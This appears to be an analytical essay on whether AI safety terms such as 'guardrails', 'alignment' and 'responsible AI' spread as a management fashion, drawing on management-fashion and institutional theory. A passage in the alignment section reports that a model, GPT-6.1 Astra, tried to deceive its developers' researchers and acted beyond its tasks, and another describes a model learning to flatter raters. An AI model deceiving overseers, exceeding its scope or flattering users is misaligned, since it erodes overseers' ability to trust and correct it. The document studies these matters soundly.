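# How AI Safety Vocabulary Spreads as a Management Fashion, and What It Loses

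## What do "guardrails", "responsible AI" and "alignment" mean to the people who build AI?

AI safety vocabulary is the set of terms that researchers and engineers use for the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. It includes "alignment", "guardrails", "red teaming" and "human in the loop", and "responsible AI" is closely related. Since the late 2010s these terms have spread from laboratories and engineering teams to software vendors, consultants, company boards and civil servants. Scholars of organisations have two main theories about this kind of spread. Management-fashion theory holds that managers temporarily share a belief that some technique is at the forefront of progress, while consultants, business media and business schools promote it. The theory of institutional isomorphism tries to explain why organisations in one field come to resemble each other, whether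 through coercion, imitation or shared professional norms. Under either theory, an organisation can adopt a word without doing the work it used to name. Judging whether this has happened with AI requires knowing what that work was.

### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's own goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The word describes the model, the trained program that turns an input into an output using numerical weights adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It leaves open whose these are, since they may be the developer's, the user's or those of society at large.

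Most developers pursue alignment by training a model further after its initial training on a large body of text. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings are an imperfect measure of good behaviour because raters make mistakes and have biases, and a model can learn to please them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that only praises a user's haiku, even though it has the wrong number of syllables.

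Another method starts from written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a long document that it calls a constitution. Claude uses the document to produce material that later versions can train on, including conversations where the principles matter, answers that fit them and rankings of possible answers. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a similar process on a small scale. Researchers gave a language model written specifications of 66 values, one at a time, including "non-condescending engagement". From its output they assembled 5,000 example prompts and answers per value, then trained other models on them.

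Neither method is guaranteed to work, and Anthropic warns readers of a "gap between intention and reality", so developers measure how their models behave. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often the model's conduct was flagged for serious misalignment. Astra drew roughly half as many flags as its predecessor. Later that month OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and to act beyond the scope of its tasks, according to the press reports that Gangwar (2026) summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.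 Engineers would call this an alignment failure, since nobody had asked for the deception, and a list of forbidden words would hardly have caught it.

### How a guardrail works

A guardrail, in the technical sense, is a check around a model that screens what goes in or comes out, without changing the model itself. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a page of documentation from Amazon's cloud business, sets out a typical sequence:

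1. A user's request arrives, and the guardrail compares it with several policies at once, covering such things as banned topics, offensive content, personal data and particular words.
2. If the request breaks a policy, the user gets a prewritten refusal and the system discards the call to the model.
3. If the request passes, the model's answer goes through the same kind of check.
4. The answer then reaches the user unchanged, reaches the user with sensitive details masked, or gives way to another prewritten message.

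The checks vary. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) mentions lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, and a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable. For systems that run code or use other software, a monitor can inspect each action and stop the run. The consultancy McKinsey describes a version with a corrector, which rewrites a flagged answer and resubmits it until it passes or the attempts run out.

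This sequence doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't change the model's goals either. Without the filter, the model behaves exactly as it did before. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a model with no filter answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from a test set. With a filter in front, it answered two, because the filter stopped 517 of the requests before they reached the model, whose own disposition to answer had not changed. An external filter also has no access to the model's internal computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) treats this as the most important weakness of the design, while noting that most production systems use external filters.

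Engineers have good reasons to use external filters. They are modular and easy to update, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out, and a company that rents its model can add one without retraining anything. Engineers mostly regard filters and alignment training as complementary. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA toolkit that acts as a proxy between user and model, and advises developers to combine it with alignment training. The paper calls the effects of that training "embedded rails", so even engineers used the vocabulary a little loosely. The toolkit's moderation checks also use a well-aligned language model to vet each message, so this guardrail depends on alignment work.

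Amer and colleagues call a guard, or filter, "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both. A guard that blocks everything is sound, but exactness is harder to achieve. They prove that when a model can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine whether the policy forbids any given string. Such an algorithm could serve as an exact guard, and any exact guard would itself be such an algorithm. A guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many errors, because an engineer could correct a finite number with a list and so make the guard exact. A policy that bans a set of phrasings can be decidable, but one that judges text by its truth, or by what it does when a computer runs it, is undecidable in its idealised form. The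 theorem rules out a general guarantee that filters will be perfect, but it sets no minimum for the average error, so a filter may still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

Business writers use "guardrail" much more broadly. In IBM's page *What are AI guardrails?*, Krantz and Jonker (2025) include policies, technical controls and monitoring, and they count governance as a "zeroth" guardrail. McKinsey's list includes "alignment guardrails", which keep generated text to its purpose and can protect brand consistency. These filter output and have little to do with alignment as a property of a model. The narrow sense is convenient because a check either runs on a given message or does not.

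### Safety, responsibility and the people involved

AI safety is the wider field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to it if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Researchers have not agreed on a boundary, and many talk as though the field dealt only with catastrophic risks from future systems, which would leave bias and privacy at the margin. Specific activities are easier to recognise as safety work, such as removing dangerous material from training data or testing whether a model will explain how to make a toxic chemical.

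Responsible AI is an umbrella term for an organisation's principles, roles and procedures for developing and using AI acceptably. It is the loosest of these terms, and it describes an organisation, whereas alignment describes a model. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has well over a hundred entries, including alignment, red-teaming and human in the loop, but none for responsible AI or guardrail (it uses "safeguard" instead). At a minimum, practising responsible AI would mean that a named person reviews a proposed use of AI before launch and has the power to send it back. A published list of values would not be enough, though the procedure might start there.

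In red teaming, people on the defender's side mount an organised attack on a system to find inputs that make it misbehave. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the exercise should closely mirror deployment conditions, with the attacker playing an ill-intentioned user. Bengio and colleagues cite an initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A team that spends a week trying to break a chatbot and writes down what worked has done red teaming, but it still hasn't tested ordinary use. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski stress this limit in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and have an interest in companies wanting more than filters and attacks, but the point seems right.

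A human in the loop is a person who reviews or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes this from a guardrail, which checks automatically. If a customer-support agent (a model that can take actions) tries to cancel an order, the software records a request for approval and resumes the run only after it receives an answer. The guide's sample code, which is only a demonstration, prints a notice that approval is required and then approves every pending request itself. If a developer pasted it in unchanged, no person would review the requests.

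Even a real reviewer may add little, because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. Bengio and colleagues say human review is often impractical in settings such as chat applications with millions of users. Amer and colleagues say reviewers need the information, time and authority to challenge what the system does, and they call a reviewer without these a "token human-in-the-loop".

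### The word, the policy, the practice and the outcome

An organisation can have guardrails, responsible AI or alignment at four levels: the word, the written policy, the daily practice and the outcome. A bank might rent a language model from a large developer, build a customer chatbot on it, and announce that the chatbot has "guardrails". According to McKinsey, the financial company ING built a similar chatbot, with filters for sensitive information and risky advice.

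At the level of the word, the invented bank has only made an announcement. It could have published the same sentence with no filter in place, or used "guardrails" to mean a page of rules on the intranet, which Krantz and Jonker's definition allows.

At the policy level, a document sets out for staff what the chatbot may and may not do. It might forbid the chatbot to give investment advice or disclose another customer's details, and require an employee to approve any refund. By the standard of Amer and colleagues, a good policy also specifies which errors the bank will tolerate, how often, in which uses and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes.

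Putting guardrails into practice means keeping the checks running after launch, which can depend on small settings. In October 2025, the documentation for an OpenAI guardrails library described a default under which a check that fails to run, for example because of an invalid model name, is treated as having found nothing wrong. The conversation continues unless a developer has chosen the stricter mode. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, when several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that gives the final answer. So the bank could have bought a guardrail and written it into policy, and still have nothing screening a particular message. The bank also needs someone to keep testing the filters, as AWS recommends, because AWS updates the models behind them automatically. Someone also has to read the refund requests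 before approving them.

The outcome is whether customers come to less harm than they would have without these measures, and good practice does not guarantee that they will. Burt and colleagues note that inaccurate financial guidance can sound plausible and contain no banned word. Every check may run correctly and still let the chatbot wrongly tell a customer that she can withdraw her savings early without a penalty. Amer and colleagues emphasise that blocking can also hurt people. A customer who asks whether a text message requesting her PIN is genuine might trigger the filter for sensitive information and get a stock refusal when she needs a warning.

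The opposite mismatch between levels is also possible. A bank may run excellent filters and never mention them, and a chatbot that hardly anyone uses will have a clean record with no filter. The bank's filters do nothing for the model's alignment, which is mostly the work of the developer that trained it.

Another bank's press office could copy the announcement in an afternoon. Writing the policy would take longer, keeping the checks running would cost money every month, and finding out whether customers were better off might take years. The word may therefore spread without some or all of the other three levels.

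## What makes a management idea a fashion?

Long before AI, management ideas often spread quickly through business and faded just as quickly. In the early 1980s American companies rushed to set up quality circles, meetings where workers discuss how to improve the product. A few years later most of the largest companies that had tried them had stopped. Eric Abrahamson, an organisations scholar at Columbia University, proposed a theory of such episodes in 1991. His revision of it, *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996), defines a management fashion as "a relatively transitory collective belief" that some technique leads progress in rational management. The belief counts as a fashion only if fashion setters, meaning consultants, gurus, business media and business schools, have spread it. A rise and fall in popularity is not enough, because a government could produce one by requiring a technique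 and later dropping the requirement.

### How fashion setters make a fashion

In Abrahamson's theory, investors, employees and customers expect managers to use the most efficient means to important ends (a norm of rationality). Often nobody knows which means are most efficient, or even which ends matter most. A manager can still look rational by using a technique that these groups believe in, and may lose their support by ignoring it. They also expect managers to keep replacing old techniques with better ones (a norm of progress). Because managers have to look up to date, there is a steady demand for new techniques.

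In 1991 Abrahamson explained this demand mainly by collective taste, much as one might explain clothing fashions. The 1996 version keeps some psychological causes. Managers want to stand out without looking deviant, they grow hopeful about new remedies when they are frustrated, and those at admired companies drop a technique once less admired companies copy it. But managers also have real problems. Foreign competition may be taking their customers, or they may have to balance central control against local freedom, a trade-off with no permanent answer.

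Fashion setters meet this demand in four stages. First, a practising manager often creates a technique, though a consultant may invent one or revive a forgotten one. Fashion setters then select a few techniques to promote. Abrahamson admits that researchers know almost nothing about this stage, but he suggests that fashion setters have only a vague sense of what managers want and learn from what sells. Similarly, when buyers liked rounder cars in the 1980s, designers made the next year's models even rounder.

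In the third stage, which Abrahamson calls processing, fashion setters write a rhetoric, the spoken and written case for the technique. It has to persuade managers that their organisation is falling short in some important way and that this technique is the most efficient remedy. Some of these arguments rest on solid research, as they did for job enrichment, which aims to make employees' work more satisfying. Others only cite a successful company. Promoters of quality circles, for example, argued that Japanese firms used them and were beating their competitors. In the last stage, fashion setters spread the rhetoric through magazines, books and journals of their own.

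Belief in the technique then fades. *The fashion of management fashion* (Clark, 2004) lists five steps that other researchers have described: invention, dissemination, acceptance, disenchantment and decline. Users become disenchanted as they compare the promises with their results. Staw and Epstein (2000) describe the history of such techniques as "a list of claims not quite substantiated and promises not quite fulfilled". Consultants also have a financial reason to disparage the old technique, since they have a new one to sell.

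In management fashion theory, calling a technique a "fashion" does not imply that it is dysfunctional. Abrahamson and a later co-author said so explicitly, as *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts* (Aksom, 2022) points out. If real problems help create the demand, a fashion can teach thousands of managers about both a problem and a plausible remedy. Some readers took Abrahamson's 1996 article as an insult to managers, and others as a welcome attack on consultants. In a reply, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), Abrahamson said both groups had missed the point, which was to take fashions seriously "precisely because they are not only sociopsychological phenomena".

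Other researchers view fashions more favourably. Van Veen (2002), in *Four views on management fashions*, sees much of an idea's value in how people use it, and credits fashions with keeping knowledge about management alive. *Taking Leadership Fashions Seriously* adds that some fashionable ideas carry moral as well as technical advice, which seems relevant to a phrase like "responsible AI". A fashionable idea may or may not work, and it can do serious damage. Abrahamson mentions the thousands of employees who lost their jobs when organisations took up business process reengineering, the radical redesign of how work gets done.

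### Quality circles and the waves that followed

Abrahamson's main evidence is a count of the articles on quality circles listed each year in ABI Inform, a database of business periodicals. The number rose steeply in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. He also measured the thickness of the volumes that the International Association of Quality Circles published after its annual meetings, and it rose and fell in much the same way.

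Surveys suggest that the use of circles rose and fell roughly along with the talk about them. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting circles between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate for the Fortune 500 was 90 per cent. According to a survey published in 1988, more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987. "Adoption" may have meant very different things, though, since a company with one circle in one factory could truthfully say it had adopted them.

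Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management Fashion*, studied the wording of articles as well as their number. While quality circles were gaining popularity, articles about them were enthusiastic, emotional and often badly reasoned. They became calmer and more qualified as that popularity declined. Abrahamson and Fairchild call this superstitious learning, meaning that people feel they are learning but are mistaken about what causes what. They also found that different kinds of promoter started and stopped at different times, which helps explain the shape of the popularity curve. It may explain some of the change in tone too, if the enthusiasts stopped writing and more cautious authors continued.

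One fashion may also prepare the way for the next. Five techniques for managing employees became popular one after another in the later twentieth century: management by objectives, job enrichment, quality circles, total quality management and reengineering. The abstracts of 12,174 articles about them, published between 1971 and 2000, contain two vocabularies. One concerns procedures, measurement and pay, with words such as "deadline" and "efficiency", and the other concerns feelings and relationships, with words such as "commitment" and "family". Abstracts on management by objectives contain 2.3 words of the first kind for every one of the second. The ratio drops to 1.2 for job enrichment, then rises to 1.3 for quality circles, 1.8 for total quality management and 2.2 for reengineering.

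Yet consecutive fashions had less vocabulary in common than fashions further apart. On average, consecutive pairs shared 65 per cent of the words in the shorter of their two word lists, while other pairs shared 77 per cent. Promoters seem to have kept moving in one direction but chosen new words each time, which would make a modest change look like a new start. However, five techniques are weak evidence for a general rule, and the overlap depends partly on how many articles each technique attracted.

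### Success stories about total quality management

*The rhetoric and reality of total quality management* (Zbaracki, 1998) examines what happens inside organisations that adopt a technique, which articles about the technique cannot show. Total quality management is an effort to reduce defects and improve processes across a whole organisation, partly by using statistics. Zbaracki followed it in five organisations through interviews, internal documents and direct observation. He spoke to between nine and sixteen people in each, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study.

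He found a cycle in which managers heard success stories about total quality management from elsewhere and used them to design their own programmes. The programmes then ran into difficulty, because some people did not understand the technique and the statistics intimidated others. When managers described their programmes afterwards, they filtered their experience into another success story for the next managers to hear. In some of the firms, workers had little idea what total quality management was, according to the notes on the study for *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations.

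This can happen without anyone lying. If each manager leaves out what went badly, public accounts of the technique become a little more favorable with every round. Five cases are too few to show how common the cycle was. But the sites included both government bodies and businesses, and they had adopted the technique for different reasons, so the habits of a single industry are unlikely to explain it.

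### Why vague ideas travel

Total quality management could mean statistical control of a production line or a general wish to do better, and this looseness probably helped it spread. In *What's in a fashion?*, Benders and Van Veen (2001) use the term "interpretive viability" for ambiguity that lets different users read their own purposes into an idea. Their example is business process reengineering in the Netherlands.

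Suppose the directors of an insurance company are discussing whether to reengineer. The head of technology expects new software, the finance director expects fewer staff, and the head of customer service hopes to answer letters sooner, so all three can vote yes. If the proposal had specified 200 redundancies and no new software, it might have lost two of those votes. A loose definition also benefits consultants, because it can cover services they already sell. If the project disappoints, its supporters can say the company never did real reengineering.

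This kind of vagueness need not be a trick. Cappellaro et al. (2023) distinguish ambiguity inherent in organisational decisions from ambiguity that people create strategically. The vagueness must also have a limit, since a manager would have no reason to adopt a word that could mean anything. Benders and Van Veen refer only to "a certain degree of ambiguity".

Interpretive viability makes a fashion hard to measure. A researcher can count the companies that own a certain machine, but management ideas have no material part to count, as Madsen and Stenheim (2013) observe in *Doing research on 'management fashions'*. Two companies that report using the same idea may also be doing different things. Benders and Van Veen therefore depart from Abrahamson and define a fashion as a temporary burst of management talk together with the organisational changes associated with it. Researchers can at least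 look for talk and changes separately, whereas the shared belief in Abrahamson's definition is hard to observe.

### Talk is easier to count than use

Most early research on management fashions relied on article counts, which are easy to collect and cover long periods. Madsen and Stenheim argue that such counts are a poor guide to what organisations do. A technique can get wide coverage and little use, or stay in use after journalists lose interest. Surveys reach many organisations but usually record adoption only as a yes or no, and people may exaggerate in interviews. Direct observation is the best way to check whether what organisations say matches what they do, but few researchers have tried it because it takes a long time and companies are reluctant to allow it.

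Even as a measure of talk, a count of articles depends on which publications a researcher includes. *Handling management ideas* (Nijholt, Heusinkveld and Benders, 2014) found that magazines with few resources were more inclined to work with consulting firms and advertisers to create interest in an idea. Some articles are therefore closer to sales material than to evidence of what managers think. *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?* (Spell, 1999) found that fashions appeared in the popular press before the academic literature. But *Popular concepts and the business management press* (Rüling, 2005) compared four ideas over 18 years and found no general lag between the popular press and the academic literature. *The diffusion of management fads* (Pollach, 2022) found that most fads rose and fell in popular and academic journals at the same time.

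A fall in the count is the hardest result to interpret. Perkmann and Spicer (2008), in *How are management fashions institutionalized?*, point out that total quality management had lasting effects on how organisations deal with quality after the excitement had passed. Aksom goes further and argues that coverage of a widely adopted technique may drop because the technique has become ordinary. Heusinkveld and Benders (2012), in *On sedimentation in management fashion*, describe a middle case in which parts of an old fashion remain in an organisation and affect later attempts at change.

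Defenders of the theory can accept much of this. Abrahamson put adoption surveys next to his article counts, and he recommended field studies of how managers use a technique. Sales material in a magazine is also good evidence of whether fashion setters are promoting something. But an article count alone is not enough to establish that companies adopted or abandoned a technique.

Another objection is that people call an idea a fashion only after it has failed. Techniques that survive are excluded by definition, so the theory can never be wrong. The people who apply the label have interests too. Abrahamson counts business schools among the fashion setters and warns that they will lose support if they seem to lag behind. A professor who dismisses a consultant's idea as a fashion is therefore judging a competitor. *Management knowledge in the mirror* applies the argument to the scholars themselves,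 treating the growth of research on management fashion in the 2000s as a case study.

Much of Abrahamson's definition can be checked while an idea is still popular. An observer can find out who is promoting it, what they promise and what they are selling, and can sometimes foresee its decline. In 1985, Lawler and Mohrman predicted that companies would soon give up quality circles, and by 1987 most of the Fortune 500 adopters apparently had. This was not a very bold forecast, because the number of articles had been falling since 1983. But the definition also requires the belief to be transitory, which nobody can confirm until it has passed.

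Abrahamson and Piazza (2020) survey three decades of this research in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age*. They accept that techniques come and go in waves, "often quite unpredictably", and point out that social media and constant internet access have changed how managers find and discuss new practices. A count of magazine articles now misses much of that discussion. Perkmann and Spicer note that management fashion theory explains why fashion setters keep undermining established techniques, and so does little to explain why some techniques last. They suggest that a practice is more likely to last when people build rules, working models and shared values around it.

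### Four predictions for AI

If AI safety vocabulary is a management fashion, talk about "guardrails" and "responsible AI" should have risen steeply, and faster than use of the practices these terms refer to. The share of AI articles that use the terms is a fairer measure of talk than a raw count, which would be misleading because AI articles of every kind have multiplied. That share then needs to be compared with some evidence of how much the practices are used.

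If AI safety vocabulary is a management fashion, sellers should have done much of the promoting. Consultants, software vendors and business media would be telling managers that they have a dangerous gap and offering to close it, often with success stories that are hard to check. Such promotion distinguishes a fashion from other kinds of popularity better than a steep rise in use does, even if the sellers are right about the gap. Words that spread mainly because laws required them would not be a fashion in Abrahamson's sense.

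If AI safety vocabulary is a management fashion, the meanings of its words should have widened as more kinds of organisation adopted them. "Guardrail" is a good word to test because its technical sense is narrow, so it is obvious when people start using it for a policy document or a committee. Any successful word may widen a little in meaning, but interpretive viability would mean that buyers use one word for incompatible things while believing that they agree.

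Finally, the words should become less common or be replaced by new names for much the same services. Articles on quality circles rose and fell back in only about six years, but some of the AI vocabulary may be too young to have faded by December 2026. Its survival until then would therefore be weak evidence against the theory. A decline would also be weak evidence for it, since people stop discussing things that have become routine. Renaming would be stronger evidence, particularly if a vendor sold the same product under both names.

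## Why do organisations come to use the same words, and why may nothing else change?

A company can take up a new word without a consultant selling it. Managers may notice that regulators, customers and job applicants already expect a well-run company to have whatever the word refers to. Meyer and Rowan (1977) built a theory on such expectations in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Their article became a foundation of institutional theory, which explains organisations by what society expects of them as well as by what their work requires.

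### How structures win trust

An organisation's formal structure is its chart of departments and jobs, along with its official goals, policies and procedures. Meyer and Rowan doubted earlier scholars' usual assumption that organisations built such structures to coordinate complicated work, because researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out and inspections were too vague to control anything.

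Meyer and Rowan's explanation was legitimacy, meaning acceptance as a proper organisation of its kind. People come to believe that a certain department or procedure is the right technical means to some end, and they keep believing it whether or not anyone has checked. Meyer and Rowan call such beliefs myths, although a myth in their sense can be true. An organisation that adopts the approved structure can more easily get loans, donations and customers, and is less exposed to charges of negligence.

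One of their examples is the No Smoking sign. A company needs the sign to avoid looking negligent, whether or not anyone enforces it. Companies also hire economists whose analyses may go unread. If a plan fails, the managers can use those analyses to show investors that they took prudent steps.

Meyer and Rowan thought language was a very important part of this process. When a manager says that the engineers will solve a problem, listeners feel reassured without knowing who the engineers are or what they will do. They write that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services". Similarly, a sentence like "our responsible AI team reviews every new product" can reassure people who have never met the team.

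A structure that pleases outsiders may be a nuisance to the people doing the work. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even when the buses are nearly empty. Managers could refuse to adopt the structure, but they would lose support. If they openly admitted that it didn't suit the work, they would undermine the belief that made it valuable. They could also promise reform, but they would be conceding that the present structure is wrong.

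According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations usually avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the structure without making daily work follow it. Managers delegate the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little information about results. In their example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Decoupling depends on everyone assuming that everyone else is acting in good faith, so a serious inspection threatens it. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept credentials at face value, partly because this is more predictable than inspecting.

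Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud. People who have publicly committed themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether society gains or loses overall. Their argument applies better to organisations whose output is hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car and sue over a bad one, but it is much harder to show that a school produced a bad graduate. AI safety seems closer to schooling, because a bank's customer can tell whether a chatbot answers quickly but not whether its filters ran.

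The 1977 article offers examples and hypotheses but no new data. Later researchers found cases that fit. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of this research, describes a radical reform at Swedish Rail. Managers expected near chaos when they introduced it, but the trains ran and the operational supervisors worked much as before.

### Coercion, imitation and shared training

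Meyer and Rowan explained why one organisation might adopt an approved structure. In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* tried to explain why whole fields of organisations become alike. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Powell had noticed colourfully dressed students going into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes. The students changed clothes because they knew what interviewers expected, and organisations may conform to expectations in a similar way.

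DiMaggio and Powell call the process isomorphism. They argued that market competition was no longer the main force making organisations bureaucratic, and that the state and the professions had taken its place. They distinguish three pressures:

- Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as a government that can punish it or a large customer that can stop buying. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, includes human oversight among its requirements for high-risk AI systems.
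- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful, as a bank might copy a larger rival's statement on responsible AI.
- Normative pressure comes from shared ideas of what is right, which people often acquire through professional training. Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, give the real answers of one decision maker, under the name "Dana", who studied AI ethics and now designs responsible AI frameworks in a large company.

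The pressures can overlap. If a regulator asks for "appropriate oversight" without defining it, a bank may hire someone like Dana, who looks up what other banks have done.

Later studies help explain who copies whom. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe research on a financial company that compared itself with others to improve. It imitated very prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. Words could easily spread through such recruitment, since executives bring their vocabulary with them when they change jobs.

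The evidence that organisations become more alike is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Most studies measure how far a practice has spread and assume that similarity follows. One analysis that pooled earlier studies did find that all three pressures make organisations more similar. But American colleges' programmes became more varied as their field matured, because the colleges were also competing for students and wanted to stand out.

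The result depends on what researchers measure, too. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found that public organisations in the United Kingdom largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common way of working. In American schools, Meyer, Scott and Strang found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than at the lower ones, which are closer to the teaching. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, which lets organisations share a structure while their daily practices differ. If AI follows the same pattern, two banks may have almost interchangeable responsible AI policies while their engineers work quite differently.

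### Two ways for a policy to fail

The invented bank's policy requires an employee to approve every refund its chatbot proposes. Suppose requests pile up, and the employee on duty starts approving them fifty at a time without opening any. The bank can still show the policy to a regulator, but nobody is reviewing refunds. This is policy-practice decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily work.

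Now suppose that the employee reads every request carefully and writes down a reason for each decision, exactly as the bank's policy requires. This hardly protects customers, because most of the harm to them comes from the chatbot's bad advice about savings accounts, which has nothing to do with refunds. Carrying out a policy faithfully although it does little for its intended goal is called means-ends decoupling. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed the policy would find nothing wrong.

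Bromley and Powell (2012) drew this distinction in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, arguing that gaps between means and ends have become more common and more consequential than gaps between policy and practice. Outsiders increasingly demand that organisations be transparent and accountable, which pushes them to do what their policies say but doesn't ensure that the policies work. The paper reviews earlier research rather than counting cases, so it is better evidence that means-ends decoupling exists than of how common it is.

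They also describe what happens when organisations try to monitor work whose link to its goal is unclear. Internal structures become more complex, reform never ends, and resources often go to things other than the main goal. At the bank, the directors cannot easily see whether customers are safer, so they ask how many refunds staff have reviewed, and someone has to compile the figures. The next year a consultant suggests a longer form. Staff might otherwise have spent this time testing the chatbot's advice.

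Strict enforcement can even make the problem worse. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Wijen's argument that when cause and effect are hard to see, rigid rules take away the flexibility people need to reach the goal. An employee who must complete the same form for every refund may have no time to look into an odd pattern of complaints about savings accounts. Yet loosening the rules would make it easier to approve refunds in batches again, so a regulator that tries to close one gap may widen the other.

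It is unclear how much the bank has to know for this to count as decoupling. Meyer and Rowan meant a deliberate separation. Boxenbaum and Jonsson leave open whether an organisation is decoupling if its members sincerely believe they are carrying out the policy and only outsiders disagree. The bank's sincerity affects how much blame it deserves, but not how much money a customer loses by following the chatbot's bad advice.

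### Do late adopters only go through the motions?

Organisations adopt some structures for efficiency and others for legitimacy, and the mix of motives might change as a structure spreads. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, tested this with American cities that adopted civil service reform, which meant hiring employees by formal rules rather than political favour, between 1880 and 1935. The reform spread quickly among cities where the state required it and gradually where the state did not. Among cities without a state requirement, a city's characteristics helped to predict adoption before 1915, which suggests that these cities were trying to solve particular problems. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that late adopters were conforming to a new idea of how a proper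 city government should look.

This evidence is indirect, because the motive is inferred from the absence of a correlation. If the cities with the worst problems had already adopted the reform, the remaining ones may have been too alike for their characteristics to predict adoption well. Late adopters could also have seen that the reform worked elsewhere. Boxenbaum and Jonsson mention such learning as a plausible alternative explanation for the second stage of a spread like this.

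Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, used surveys and archives to study when and how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management. Early adopters adapted the technique to their own circumstances and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy instead. The AI equivalent would be one bank designing its filters around its own chatbot's mistakes, and another later switching on a vendor's default settings because other banks use them.

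However, Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, also studied the technique in American hospitals and concluded that early and late adopters alike hoped for both efficiency and legitimacy. These results are compatible, because a late adopter may sincerely want better care and still copy the standard programme for lack of a better idea. But they count against the view that only early adopters are trying to solve problems.

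Researchers can use share buybacks to check whether organisations do what they announce, which neither hospital study set out to do. A company publicly announces that it will buy back its own shares, and any purchases appear in its accounts. A 2001 study by Westphal and Zajac followed large American corporations under outside pressure to adopt buyback programmes. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that some companies announced programmes and did not carry them out. This happened more often where top executives had power over the board, and where executives had done this before or had social ties to companies that had. So this decoupling of announcement from action may itself spread by imitation.

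A company may have an honest reason for not carrying out a buyback, such as a shortage of cash or a share price it considers too high, but such reasons wouldn't obviously be more common in companies with powerful executives. Westphal and Zajac had also found that late adopters of long-term pay plans for chief executives were less likely than early ones to put the plans into effect. In another study, they found that a company's market value rose when it adopted an approved practice, whether or not it implemented it. If the announcement alone raises the company's value, an executive has less reason to carry out the plan.

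These studies suggest that late adopters are probably more likely to conform for appearance's sake, but we can't infer much about any one organisation from when it adopted a practice. A bank that adopts guardrails late may be copying its competitors, or it may have waited until good filters were cheap. Nobody can be sure who is late while a practice is still spreading. Timing is even less informative when a government requires would-be early and late adopters to act on the same day.

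Who is watching may matter more than timing, and pressure seems to do more good when it comes from someone who can check the result. In a survey of 302 senior financial executives, Stevens and colleagues found that executives were less likely to ignore their company's ethics code in strategic decisions when they felt strong pressure from suppliers, customers or shareholders. Marquis and Qian found that companies were reluctant to decouple if they had a close relationship with the government and might be monitored. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson also cite research in which organisations decoupled when they were strongly coerced to adopt a practice, and more so when they distrusted whoever was coercing them.

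### When a court accepts the structure as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gave a reason to doubt that decoupling always carries a large legal risk for a company, even though a judge can demand documents and question witnesses. Her argument began with American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which prohibited discrimination but left employers much freedom in how to comply. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced when 52 organisations adopted various personnel practices. She found that the laws had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that formal grievance procedures for non-union workers spread as a result.

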